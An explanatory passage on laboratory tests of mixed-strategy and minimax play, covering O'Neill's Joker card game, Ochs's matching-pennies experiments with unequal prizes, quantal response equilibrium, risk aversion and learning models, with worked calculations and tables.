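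To find the row player's mixture, suppose she plays the Joker with probability j and each number card with probability n, so that j + 3n = 1. If the column player chooses the Joker, she wins with probability j. If he chooses a number card, she wins by playing either of the other two, which has probability 2n. Setting j = 2n gives n = 0.2 and j = 0.4, and she wins 40 per cent of rounds whatever he does. She cannot gain by treating the number cards differently, because he could then choose the one she uses most and match it more often. The column player's mixture is the same, and it wins him 60 per cent of rounds.

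### Reducing the game to two actions

The three number cards have the same role in the game, so Walker and Wooders treat them as a single action, "non-Joker". If two players both choose number cards at random, the cards differ two times out of three, so the row player's winning chances become:

| | Joker | Number card |
|---|---|---|
| Joker | 1 | 0 |
| Number card | 0 | 2/3 |

The formulas for a two-by-two game give each player a Joker probability of (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4 and give the game a value of 0.4. Over 105 rounds, the row player should therefore win 42 on average.

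The entry of 2/3 is correct if at least one of the two players chooses among the three number cards with equal probability and independently of the other player. It fails if, for example, the row player always plays the Ace, Two and Three in order and the column player notices, because he could then match her number card every time. If he continued to use the Joker in 40 per cent of rounds, she would win only the 16 per cent in which both chose it. Her win rate with number cards would have fallen to zero, but her Joker frequency could still be exactly 0.4, and a runs test on Jokers and non-Jokers would not detect the pattern.

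O'Neill's players show little sign of this problem. Walker and Wooders list every player's choices and win rates, which imply that both players chose a number card in 973 rounds and that the row player won 661 of them, or 67.9 per cent. This is close to the 66.7 per cent in the table.

### Results for the players as a group

Wang (2024), in *Experiments Games with Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, gives the average frequency of each card:

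| | Ace | Two | Three | Joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Row players | 22.1% | 21.5% | 20.3% | 36.2% |
| Column players | 22.6% | 17.9% | 16.9% | 42.6% |

Row players won 1,077 of the 2,625 rounds, or 41.0 per cent, which is well within chance variation of the 40 per cent that minimax predicts. However, the win share is a weak test in this game, because two people who each picked one of their four cards at random would give the row player 7 wins in 16, or 43.75 per cent. The Joker frequencies are better evidence for minimax, since people picking at random would choose the Joker only 25 per cent of the time. By the distance measure at the end of the previous section, the two roles' average Joker frequencies are about 0.05 from minimax, compared with 0.21 for random picking.

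The joint frequencies are also fairly close to the prediction:

| Outcome | Rounds predicted | Rounds observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both play the Joker | 420 | 416 |
| Only the row player plays the Joker | 630 | 533 |
| Only the column player plays the Joker | 630 | 703 |
| Both play a number card | 945 | 973 |

Pearson's test nevertheless rejects minimax for these totals, with a statistic of 24.3 on three degrees of freedom. It also rejects a Joker frequency of 0.4 for each role, with statistics of 16.2 for the row players and 7.6 for the column players.

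Pooled tests exaggerate the evidence for a common bias when players differ from one another. A fairer test compares the 25 individual Joker frequencies in each role with 0.4, using their spread to estimate how far their average could deviate by chance. This gives a p-value of 0.05 for the row players' shortfall and 0.23 for the column players' excess, so the evidence that everyone in a role shares a bias is much weaker than the pooled statistics suggest.

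There is still a reason to expect row players to play the Joker less than 40 per cent of the time and column players to play it more. Suppose everyone makes some mistakes, which pull the frequency of the Joker towards 25 per cent. When row players use the Joker less than 40 per cent of the time, it becomes the column players' best card, because it wins whenever the row player shows a number. If column players respond by using it more, the Joker becomes the row players' best card too, which keeps their use of it from falling much further.

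A quantal response equilibrium is the point where this process balances. In this equilibrium, proposed by McKelvey and Palfrey in 1995, players choose better actions more often but not always, and expect the same of others. Wang reports that the predicted Joker frequencies are 36.0 per cent for row players and 42.7 per cent for column players, almost exactly the observed averages. The fit is less impressive than it looks because researchers choose the value of one parameter, which sets how strongly players respond to payoffs, to suit the data. It is still some evidence for the model, since adjusting one parameter could not match every possible pair of frequencies. The win rates also agree with the explanation, since players in both roles won more often with the Joker. Row players won 43.8 per cent of their Joker rounds and 39.4 per cent of the others, while column players won 62.8 and 56.1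 per cent.

Neither minimax nor this model explains why column players chose the Ace so much more often than the Two or the Three, since both theories give the number cards equal probabilities. Levitt and colleagues worried that the Ace might stand out, partly because most packs print the ace of spades larger than the other aces, so in their version of the game they gave players four nines or four tens of different suits. Row players could have profited from the column players' habit by avoiding the Ace. Against the average column player, an Ace would win 34.8 per cent of rounds and a Three 40.5 per cent, yet row players chose the Ace slightly more often than the Three.

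### Differences between players

Individual players differed widely, which the averages do not show. One row player used the Joker 17 times in 105 rounds, and one column player used it 76 times. The number of Jokers had a standard deviation of 11 across all 50 players, compared with the 5 expected under minimax play. Pearson's test rejects a Joker frequency of 0.4 for 18 of the 50 players, but minimax play would produce only two or three rejections. The 50 players' test statistics add up to 235, far above the critical value of 67.5.

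Players lost little money by being so far from minimax. If a column player raises his Joker frequency from 40 to 50 per cent, the row player's best reply is to play the Joker every time, which wins 50 per cent of rounds instead of 40. Over the whole session, she gains about ten extra wins, or 53 cents. If he lowers his frequency to 30 per cent, her best reply is to play a number card every time, which gains her 35 cents. These are the largest possible gains, and she would need to know his frequency from the first round to achieve them.

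In practice, opponents gained much less. The row players' win totals had a standard deviation of 6.4 rounds around the predicted 42, only a little more than the 5.0 expected by chance, but their Joker totals were about twice as spread out as chance would produce. Most of the individual departures from minimax therefore had little effect on who won, and a player who learned only from results would have had little reason to correct them.

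### Brown and Rosenthal's tests of each player

Brown and Rosenthal re-examined the same data in 1990 and concluded that they gave minimax less support than O'Neill had indicated. Their main addition was a study of the order in which each player chose cards. For each player they estimated an equation that relates the use of the Joker to what both players had done before. The lecture notes *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* write it as

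J(t+1) = a₀ + a₁J(t) + a₂J(t−1) + b₀J\*(t+1) + b₁J\*(t) + b₂J\*(t−1) + c₁J(t)J\*(t) + c₂J(t−1)J\*(t−1).

J is 1 if the player used the Joker in a round and 0 otherwise, and J\* is defined the same way for the opponent. As in the logit regression described earlier, every coefficient except the constant should be zero under minimax.

The earlier regression did not include the products, which are 1 only when both players used the Joker in the same round. Adding them allows the player's chance of using the Joker to differ after each of the four pooled outcomes, so it can also depend on who won. Only the coefficient b₀ concerns the opponent's choice in the current round, which the player cannot see. A value clearly different from zero would suggest that the player was guessing that choice.

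Wang lists the share of players for whom each set of coefficients was significant at the 5 per cent level:

| What the player's choice may depend on | Coefficients | Players with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's current choice | b₀ | 8% |
| Opponent's two previous choices | b₁, b₂ | 30% |
| Two previous outcomes | c₁, c₂ | 38% |
| Opponent's previous choices and outcomes | b₁, b₂, c₁, c₂ | 44% |
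| Own two previous choices | a₁, a₂ | 48% |
| Any of these | all seven | 62% |

If everyone had played minimax, about 5 per cent of players would have shown a significant effect on each test. The tests rejected serial independence for 24 of the 50 players based on their own past choices alone. For 15 players, the opponent's previous choices had a significant effect. Brown and Rosenthal also found no evidence that players came closer to minimax as they gained experience during the session.

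Brown and Rosenthal read the dependence on opponents' moves as a sign of what the players believed. If a player thinks the opponent draws cards at random with fixed probabilities, the opponent's last card is no help in predicting the next one. A player who reacts to it apparently expects some pattern. They therefore concluded that the players had rejected minimax as a model of their opponents' behaviour.

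The inference is plausible, but the regressions establish only that many players did not choose independently. A player who believes that the opponent plays minimax can choose cards in any way without expecting to do worse, and might use the opponent's last card in place of a coin toss. Players may also react to a loss out of frustration, without any theory about the opponent.

*Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* draws a more favourable conclusion from the same results. Only 8 per cent of players had a significant b₀, hardly more than would be expected by chance, so players apparently could not use the patterns in their opponents' play to guess the next card. On this reading, the experiment gives some support to an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which individuals depart from minimax but their opponents cannot detect the departures and so have no better reply than the one minimax assumes.

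The coefficient b₀ is a poor test of this question. Suppose a column player tends to play the Joker after a number card, and the row player notices and plays her own Joker at those moments. The equation already includes the column player's previous cards, so those cards would account for her choice and b₀ could still be zero. A simpler test is to count the rounds in which both players played the Joker. If each player had played as many Jokers as they did but timed them independently of the other's, the 25 pairs would have produced about 409 such rounds, close to the 416 observed. Row players gain when the Jokers coincide and column players gain when they do not, so on balance neither side was foreseeing the other's choices.

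Pair 2 may be an exception. The row player used the Joker 46 times and the column player 58 times, so about 25 rounds should have had two Jokers if their choices were independent. Only 18 did, and the column player won 74 rounds, the most of any player in the experiment. The row player had an exploitable habit of switching too often between Joker and non-Joker, doing so in 65 of 104 possible places, while a random shuffle of the same choices would average about 52 switches. But a shortfall in double-Joker rounds this large in one of 25 pairs is weak evidence of skill, because chance alone would produce one in more than a tenth of such experiments.

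### O'Neill's reply

In *Comments on Brown and Rosenthal's Reexamination* (1991), quoted by Levitt and colleagues, O'Neill recalled that non-cooperative game theory, which includes minimax, had found so little support by the mid-1960s that "laboratory tests ceased almost completely". Average Joker frequencies of 36 and 43 per cent, against a prediction of 40, were a marked improvement on that record. Walker and Wooders later rejected minimax on the same data, but they describe O'Neill's experiment as the one in which play had come closest to equilibrium.

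The historical comparison is good evidence that the theory has some descriptive value. It is less clear that the improvement came from O'Neill's treatment of utility. His players also knew the rules, faced a human opponent who could adapt, and played a game with payoffs they could easily understand. Each of these features was missing from at least some earlier experiments. To learn which of these differences mattered, an experimenter would need to change them one at a time.

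The comparison also does not challenge Brown and Rosenthal's central finding, because averages close to the minimax prediction are not evidence that players chose independently. Minimax theory predicts how often a group will play the Joker to within a few percentage points, but it poorly describes how most of these individuals chose.

Later experimenters ran the game again to find out what caused the failure. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, had players state their mixtures directly, and Levitt and colleagues had students, professional card players and footballers play the game.

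### Unequal win rates

Walker and Wooders applied the tests they had designed for tennis to O'Neill's players. They rejected the hypothesis of equal win rates for Joker and non-Joker cards at the 5 per cent level for 10 of the 50 players, and at the 10 per cent level for 15. The sum of the 50 Pearson statistics was 167.7, far more than chance would be likely to produce with 50 degrees of freedom. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also rejected equal win rates, with a p-value of 0.006. Brown and Rosenthal had earlier tested the players' card frequencies directly and found similar numbers of rejections.

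In this game, the row player's win rate with the Joker minus their win rate without it equals 5/3 times the amount by which the column player's Joker frequency exceeds 0.4. The same relation holds with the roles reversed and the sign changed. In pair 1, for example, the row player used the Joker only 19 times. The column player won 89 per cent of rounds with the Joker and 46 per cent without it, but used it in just 35 per cent of rounds, below the minimax rate of 40 per cent, which is optimal against a perfect opponent.

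Ten players had significantly unequal win rates across their cards. Nine of them did better with the Joker, but five of those nine used it in less than the minimax share of 40 per cent of rounds. The tenth did better with number cards but used the Joker 55 per cent of the time. An equilibrium in beliefs does not fit these pairs well, because the opponents' departures from minimax were large enough for a statistician to detect in 105 rounds, and most of the players who could have gained from them mixed in the wrong direction.

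Walker and Wooders contrast these results with professional tennis, where the same test rejected equal win rates in only one of 40 series of serves. They suggest that highly experienced and motivated players come closer to equilibrium than laboratory subjects do. But the test is less sensitive in tennis. With their invented tennis payoffs, a receiver who is ten percentage points off the minimax mixture creates a gap of only 4.5 points between the server's win rates, compared with 16.7 points for the same error in O'Neill's game. If tennis receivers had varied around minimax as widely as O'Neill's players did, after allowing for chance, the joint test on 40 series would have rejected equal win rates only about one time in six. Some of the difference between the tennis and laboratory results may therefore come from the games rather than the players.

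*Nash at Wimbledon*, a study of half a million tennis serves, applies a newer test of win rates to O'Neill's data and reaches the same conclusion as Walker and Wooders. Professional women's win rates fit the theory less closely than men's, but the women still conformed to it far more closely than O'Neill's players did. This comparison has the same weakness, because win rates in tennis probably respond less to a given error in the opponent's mixture than in O'Neill's game.

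### Too much switching

The test of serial independence does not depend on the payoffs, so the comparison with tennis is safer here. Walker and Wooders counted runs of Jokers and non-Jokers and rejected independence for 15 of the 50 players, of whom 13 switched too often and two too rarely. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on all 50 players gave a p-value of 0.000007. The tennis professionals also switched too often, but by less.

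On average, O'Neill's players switched between Joker and non-Joker slightly more often than chance would predict. They switched in 50 per cent of the possible places, whereas a random shuffle of each player's own choices would have given 46 per cent. An opponent could hardly notice a difference of that size in one session, but a few players were much more predictable. The column player in pair 20 used the Joker 52 times, about half of all rounds, and switched in 78 of 104 possible places, or 75 per cent.

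The column player in that pair followed a number card with a Joker about 74 per cent of the time, and usually followed a Joker with a number card. The row player could easily have exploited this by playing a Joker after each of the column player's number cards and a number card after each Joker. This rule would have won about 65 rounds, assuming the column player did not change in response. The row player won 46, four more than minimax predicts, and also switched too often, at 69 of 104 opportunities.

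### A missed opportunity in pair 4

The largest gap in win rates in the experiment belongs to the row player in pair 4. The column player used the Joker in 76 of the 105 rounds, or 72 per cent. Their choices combined as follows:

| | Column player: Joker | Column player: number card |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: Joker | 29 rounds, all won by row | 6 rounds, all won by column |
| Row player: number card | 47 rounds, all won by column | 23 rounds, 15 won by row |

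The row player won 29 of 35 rounds (83 per cent) with the Joker and 15 of 70 (21 per cent) without it. This player's Pearson statistic is 36.2, more than a fifth of the total for all 50 players, but the joint test would still reject equal win rates even if this player were excluded.

Against a column player who shows the Joker 72 per cent of the time, a row player should expect to win 72 per cent of the rounds in which they play the Joker and about 18 per cent of those in which they play a number card. The observed rates are a little further apart because both players showed the Joker in 29 rounds, compared with about 25 if their choices had been independent. But most of the gap comes from the column player's overuse of the Joker.

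The best reply was to play the Joker every time. If the column player had gone on as before, that would have won 76 rounds and $3.80. The row player used the Joker in only a third of rounds, won 44 and earned $2.20. The column player might have played the Joker less after meeting it repeatedly, but the row player never tested this. The row player also could have noticed the column player's habit early, because a player who shows the Joker 72 per cent of the time will usually do so at least 13 times in the first 20 rounds, which a player following minimax would do only about 2 per cent of the time.

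The column player's bias also made some sense against this opponent. Because the row player showed a number card two thirds of the time, the Joker was the column player's better action too. It won 62 per cent of the rounds in which the column player used it, compared with 48 per cent for number cards. The column player won 61 rounds in total, only two fewer than minimax would win on average.

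## Matching pennies with unequal prizes

O'Neill's players competed for the same nickel in every round, whichever card won it. If an experimenter instead raises one player's prize for winning with a particular action, equilibrium theory makes the surprising prediction that this player will choose the action as often as before and only the opponent's mixture will change.

Suppose the row player earns 4 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, while the column player earns 1 for any mismatch:

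| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the row player's probability of heads and q the column player's. In equilibrium, each player's mixture makes the other indifferent between heads and tails. The column player expects to earn 1 − p from heads and p from tails, so p = 1/2. The row player expects to earn 4q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so q = 1/5. If her prize for matching on heads were X, q would be 1/(1 + X), but p would still be 1/2 because X does not affect the column player's payoffs.

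The own-payoff effect is the tendency to choose an action more often when one's own prize for it rises. In equilibrium, this effect would not occur here. Players would choose heads half the time in equilibrium, but also if they were just tossing coins, so the useful comparison is between games with different prizes.

These games are not constant-sum, since the payoffs in the example add to 4 when both players show heads and to 1 otherwise. Experiments with them therefore test Nash equilibrium and not the argument from guaranteed payoffs, under which the row player would choose heads only one time in five. Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, studied two games in which the equilibrium and guaranteed-payoff mixtures differ, and equilibrium predicted play better in every treatment. However, in the two-action game of *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, play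 was far from both mixtures.

### Ochs's experiment

*Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria* (Ochs, 1995) compared prizes of 1, 4 and 9 for matching on heads. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports that 16 people played each of these games for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role but meeting a randomly chosen opponent each time. In every round they divided ten plays between heads and tails. They earned lottery tickets for a cash prize, which in theory makes attitudes to risk irrelevant.

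With a prize of 1, the game is ordinary matching pennies, and players in both roles chose heads about half the time. For the game with a prize of 4, Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, gives the frequencies of heads in successive blocks of rounds:

| Rounds | Row players | Column players |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% |
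| Equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

Over these 52 rounds, row players chose heads 56 per cent of the time and column players 35 per cent. When the prize was 9, the row players' share rose to roughly 60 per cent. The column players had moved in the predicted direction but not far enough, and the row players had moved although the theory predicted no change. Each average comes from only eight people, so the drop in the last four rounds may mean little.

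Column players chose heads 35 per cent of the time, so heads earned row players 1.39 points per play and tails only 0.65. Row players would have earned more by choosing heads every time. Column players did better with tails, which won 56 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for heads. Players in both roles favoured the action that earned them more, but they did not always choose it.

### Quantal response equilibrium

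Quantal response equilibrium, which came close to the average Joker frequencies in O'Neill's game, describes this kind of behaviour. In the logit version, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, fitted to a variety of experiments,

probability of heads = 1/(1 + e^(−λ × D)),

where D is the average payoff from heads minus the average payoff from tails, given how often the opponent really chooses each side. When the precision λ is zero, players toss a coin, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the better action. Because λ multiplies payoffs, doubling every prize has the same effect as doubling the precision.

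In the example, D is 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1 for the row player and (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for the column player. A logit equilibrium is a pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(5q − 1))),

q = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(1 − 2p))).

At a precision of 3, the solution is p = 0.68 and q = 0.25. If the row player chooses heads 68 per cent of the time, heads earns the column player 0.36 less than tails, so the second equation gives q = 0.25. At that q, heads earns the row player about 0.25 more than tails, so the first equation gives p = 0.68.

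The own-payoff effect arises because the column player makes mistakes. If the row player chose heads half the time, the column player would earn the same with either side and would also choose each half the time. Heads would then earn the row player 2 on average and tails only 0.5, so she would choose heads more often. This would make heads a worse choice for the column player, so he would choose it less, which would reduce her advantage from heads. Their choices settle where she still chooses heads more than half the time, because he avoids heads only if it loses more often than tails.

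The solution depends on the precision as follows:

| Precision | Row player's heads | Column player's heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| No mistakes | 0.50 | 0.20 |

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to each block of Ochs's data, and Turocy reproduced their estimates. In rounds 33 to 48, the fitted frequencies of heads were 61.4 per cent for row players and 30.1 per cent for column players, almost exactly what Ochs observed. In the first block, the fitted figure for row players was 61.6 per cent, well above the 52.7 per cent observed. The estimated precision went from 1.8 to 1.6 to 3.3, and in the last four rounds it became practically infinite. (These values are for payoffs in 1982 cents, so they are not comparable with those in the table.)

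Some of this variation may be due to chance. Turocy simulated 100 sets of 50 plays by players with a true precision of 1.5, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2. The estimates also depend on the method. Computing the equilibrium for each possible precision gave an average estimate of 1.50, whereas a quicker method that calculates expected payoffs from the observed frequencies gave 1.35. *The missing manual* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) compares the two methods in more detail.

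### Changing the stakes

Since larger payoffs act like a higher precision, the model predicts that raising all the prizes should bring play closer to Nash equilibrium. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested this with four games. Eight groups of 12 people at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) each played two of the games, with 50 rounds per game and random rematching. The table shows the prizes in cents and the average frequency of heads, calculated from the group results that Goeree and colleagues list:

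| Game | Row's prize for matching on heads / tails | Column's prize | Row: predicted | Row: observed | Column: predicted | Column: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 10 | 10 | 50% | 64% | 10% | 23% |
| B | 90 / 10 | 40 | 50% | 63% | 10% | 25% |
| C | 360 / 40 | 40 | 50% | 59% | 10% | 26% |
| D | 40 / 10 | 10 | 50% | 55% | 20% | 33% |

In all eight groups, the row players chose heads more than half the time on average across the group's two games. If each group were equally likely to fall above or below one half, the probability of all eight falling above it would be 1 in 256. The direct evidence that a larger prize increases the effect is weaker, because only two groups played both A and D. The row players' share of heads was lower with the 40-cent prize than with the 90-cent prize, by 18 percentage points in one group and 4 in the other.

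Game C multiplies every prize in game A by four. The row players moved slightly closer to one half, as the model predicts, but the column players moved away from 10 per cent. Their share also rose in both groups that played the two games, from 11 to 20 per cent in one and from 22 to 27 per cent in the other. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber concluded that the expected effects of payoff size were "not borne out", and suggested that differences between individual players might explain this.

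How people play the game seems to affect the size of the own-payoff effect. Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a similar game once, and 96 per cent of row players chose the action with the large prize. At Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2012, row players faced the same relative prizes for 50 rounds with random rematching. They chose that action 53 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from one half. But in a second game, where the other action had the larger prize, they chose that one about 60 per cent of the time. Repetition alone cannot explain the Tsinghua results, since the Caltech groups also played 50 rounds.

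### Risk aversion

In O'Neill's game, attitudes to risk did not matter because each round had only two outcomes. Here the row player has three possible outcomes: the large prize, the small prize and nothing. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, a prize of 4 is worth only twice as much to her as a prize of 1. To keep her indifferent, the column player then has to choose heads one third of the time instead of one fifth. With a prize of 9, he has to choose heads one quarter of the time. Column players in the Caltech experiment chose heads at close to these rates.

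However, risk aversion alone cannot explain the row players' behaviour. The column player can only win his prize or get nothing, so whatever his attitude to risk, he is indifferent between heads and tails only if the row player chooses heads half the time.

Logit equilibrium without risk aversion has a different problem. Goeree and colleagues found that it predicts too large an own-payoff effect, and they combined the two explanations to correct this. The table compares the Caltech results with both versions of the model, giving the row players' share of heads first and the column players' second. Payoffs are in units of 10 cents, and the precisions (4 without risk aversion, 5 with square-root satisfaction) are round numbers that suit the four games fairly well:

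| Game | Observed | Logit, no risk aversion | Logit, square-root satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64%, 23% | 74%, 13% | 60%, 27% |
| B | 63%, 25% | 57%, 11% | 55%, 26% |
| C | 59%, 26% | 57%, 10% | 55%, 26% |
| D | 55%, 33% | 65%, 23% | 56%, 35% |

With risk aversion included, the model predicts the column players' frequencies to within about 4 percentage points in every game. Risk aversion also helps explain why higher stakes had so little effect. If a player's satisfaction grows with the square root of the prize, quadrupling the prizes only doubles their value to that player, so effective precision changes less than it would for a risk-neutral player. The model still predicts too few heads for row players in game B.

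Goeree and colleagues measured risk aversion with a coefficient r, where satisfaction is proportional to money raised to the power 1 − r. An r of zero means no risk aversion, and an r of 0.5 means satisfaction is proportional to the square root of money. They estimated r at 0.42 for Ochs's games and 0.43 for the four Caltech games.

The estimate for Ochs's players is puzzling because he paid them in lottery tickets to remove the effect of risk aversion. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the procedure failed. Alternatively, r may also capture other reasons for undervaluing a large prize, such as paying less attention to its size than to the chance of winning.

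To separate risk aversion from mistakes, they designed a game in which each player has a safe action and a risky one. Payoffs are in cents:

| | Column: left (safe) | Column: right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Row: down (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

If players care only about average earnings, in Nash equilibrium the column player chooses right 53 per cent of the time and the row player chooses up equally often. Mistakes cannot bring the probability of right below one half. If it were below one half, down would pay the row player more than up, so she would choose up less than half the time. Right would then pay the column player more than left, so he would choose right more than half the time, which is a contradiction.

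Six groups of 10 or 12 students played the game for ten rounds with random rematching. Column players chose right 35 per cent of the time overall, and less than half the time in every group. Row players chose up 47 per cent of the time. Nash equilibrium with square-root satisfaction predicts 35 per cent for both right and up, so it fits the column players but not the row players. Logit equilibrium with an r of 0.44 fits both roles well.

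The same people also made ten choices between safe and risky lotteries with the payoffs from the game. Their choices implied an r of about 0.31. With the precision and r estimated from these lotteries, the model predicted frequencies close to those in the game. This is the best evidence that risk aversion affected choices in the game, because Goeree and colleagues did not adjust either number to fit them.

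### Altruism and ambiguity

Concern for the opponent's earnings can produce an own-payoff effect even if neither player makes mistakes. Suppose the column player in the original example values each point his opponent earns as much as 0.1 points of his own. He minds less when both players show heads, because she earns 4 points. To keep him indifferent, she has to choose heads 60 per cent of the time. If he disliked her winning, she would have to choose heads less than half the time.

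An altruism weight of 0.055 accounts for row players' choices in two of the Caltech games, predicting 65 per cent heads in game A and 55 per cent in game D. In game B, where the column player's own prize is four times larger, the same weight predicts 53 per cent, but row players chose heads 63 per cent of the time. Altruism also fails to explain why column players chose heads so often. If row players had the same concern for their opponents, column players should have chosen heads slightly less than 10 per cent of the time in game A, but they chose it 23 per cent of the time. Risk aversion could explain why column players chose heads more often than predicted, but not why row players did so in game B.

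Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities. A simple way to model it is to give extra weight to the worst result of each action. This has no effect in Ochs's games because the worst result of every action is zero. Eichberger and Kelsey nevertheless argue that ambiguity can explain Goeree and Holt's results. One possibility is that players who do not know the probabilities are optimistic and give extra weight to the best result instead. In the original example, a row player who gives the best result a weight of more than 1/4 would choose heads even if she expected her opponent to show tails.

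This kind of optimism fits the one-shot game, where nearly all row players went for the large prize. It is less convincing as an explanation for the Caltech groups, who had 50 rounds to learn how often their opponents chose each side and still divided their own choices between the two.

### Can the model fit anything?

As with O'Neill's data, a close fit is less impressive when researchers choose the precision to suit the results. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) generalised this objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They proved that if the theory does not restrict how errors differ between actions, some pattern of errors will reproduce any behaviour in any game.

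For example, suppose one action pays 1 and another pays 2. A player estimates the second payoff correctly but overestimates the first by 2 in nine cases out of ten and underestimates it by 18 in the other one. The errors average zero, but the player chooses the worse action 90 per cent of the time.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that researchers who apply the model almost always assume independent errors with the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, players are more likely to choose a better-paying action than a worse-paying one. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) derives the same ordering from a general class of quantal response models, without relying on the logit formula.

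In the original example, this ordering rules out most results. If the row player chose heads half the time or less, heads would pay the column player at least as much as tails, so he would choose it at least half the time. But heads would then pay her more than tails, and she would choose it more than half the time. Her share of heads must therefore be above one half. Tails then pays him more, so his share of heads must be below one half. His share must also be above one fifth for heads to pay her more. The permitted results cover 15 per cent of all possible combinations of p and q. If both players have the same logit precision, the permitted results lie on a single curve within that area.

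The average frequencies for all four Caltech games fall inside the permitted areas. So do 15 of the 16 results from individual groups. The exception is a group in game D whose row players chose heads 46 per cent of the time. The data can also contradict the model. In the game with safe and risky actions, all six groups fell outside the area permitted for players who care only about average earnings, but adding risk aversion made the model consistent with the data. As *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) points out, a test of quantal response equilibrium also tests other assumptions, including risk neutrality, so a rejection does not show which assumption is wrong.

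The size of the deviation is harder to predict than its direction. To predict it in a new experiment, a researcher needs to know the amount of noise in advance, but Goeree and colleagues' estimates of noise differed by a factor of 15 between experiments, even though their estimates of risk aversion were almost identical. They attribute the variation in noise to differences in payoff scales, procedures and groups of players. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports that even within Goeree and Holt's experiment, the two games with unequal prizes are difficult to explain with the same parameters.

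## Learning during the session

In Ochs's game with a prize of 4, the row players' share of heads rose over the first 48 rounds. Some of that change may be chance, but people who learn from their results or from watching the opponent will change their mixtures as they play. Most tests of minimax treat all of a player's choices in a session as draws from one fixed mixture, so they can pass a player whose mixture was wrong nearly all the time and reject one who found the right mixture halfway through.

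The second mistake can happen when a player in O'Neill's card game learns late. A player who used the Joker with probability 0.2 for 50 rounds and then played minimax for the other 55 would average 32 Jokers per session, instead of the 42 expected under minimax. The chi-square test would reject minimax in slightly more than half of such sessions.

### A mixture that moves

The chi-square test can also fail to reject minimax for a player who is not following it. If the column player uses the Joker with probability 0.2 in the first 52 rounds, 0.4 in the middle round and 0.6 in the last 52, the average is exactly 0.4, the minimax probability. The test rejects minimax for this player in about 4 per cent of sessions, slightly less often than for a true minimax player, because the true minimax player's total number of Jokers varies more.

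The runs test does only slightly better. When the probability is 0.2, consecutive choices differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and when it is 0.6, they differ 48 per cent of the time. The expected total is about 43 runs, just inside the acceptance band of 42 to 61 for a player with 42 Jokers. But the number of runs varies by chance, so the test rejects serial independence in roughly 40 per cent of such sessions.

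A row player who knew about the change could win about 59 of the 105 rounds, instead of 42, by showing number cards in the first half and Jokers in the second.

The simplest remedy is to compare the player's Joker frequency in the two halves of the session, which would reveal this change about 99 per cent of the time. This comparison would miss a player who alternated between 0.2 and 0.6 every quarter, since both halves would average 0.4. Drift also lowers the number of runs, while switching too often raises it, so a player who does both may look random. Wooders found that the professional footballers' errors in one half of the session tended to go with opposite errors in the other, which kept their totals close to the prediction.

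Drift by both players affects the joint frequencies too. If both raised their probability of playing the Joker from 0.2 to 0.6 halfway through the session, they would play it together in 20 per cent of rounds, compared with the 16 per cent that minimax predicts. An experimenter who saw only the totals might think that one player was anticipating the other, even though their choices were independent within each half.

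### Learning from results and learning from the opponent

In reinforcement learning, a player becomes more likely to repeat an action that has paid well. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth applied models of this kind to experiments with mixed equilibria in *Predicting how people play games* (1998). Azar and Bar-Eli write in *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?* (2009) that even a version with one adjustable parameter consistently predicted behaviour better than equilibrium did.

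Okano (2017), in *Team vs. Individual, Hypothesis Testing vs. Model Selection, and the Minimax Model*, gives a version of the rule with two main parameters. Each action j has an attraction A, which changes after every round t:

A_j(t) = φA_j(t − 1) + payoff in round t, if the player chose j,

A_j(t) = φA_j(t − 1), if the player chose something else.

The parameter φ, between 0 and 1, controls memory. At 1 the player gives all past payoffs equal weight, and at 0 only the latest payoff counts. In a game with two actions, the attractions determine the next choice through the logit formula from the previous section:

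probability of heads = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(A_heads − A_tails))).

A quantal response player responds to each action's actual average payoff given the opponent's mixture, while a reinforcement learner knows only what each action has earned so far.

In belief learning, the player instead uses the opponent's past choices to predict the next one. The attraction of an action is the average payoff it would have earned against those choices, whether or not the player used it. The model is fictitious play with some noise in the choice when all rounds have equal weight, and recent rounds count for more when φ is below 1.

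The two rules can lead to different choices after the same history. Suppose the row player in matching pennies earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, both attractions start at zero, and φ and λ are both 1. The table gives each pair of attractions in the order heads, tails:

| Round | Row's choice | Column's choice | Attractions from reinforcement | Next chance of heads | Attractions from beliefs | Next chance of heads |
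|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1, 0 | 73% | 1, 0 | 73% |
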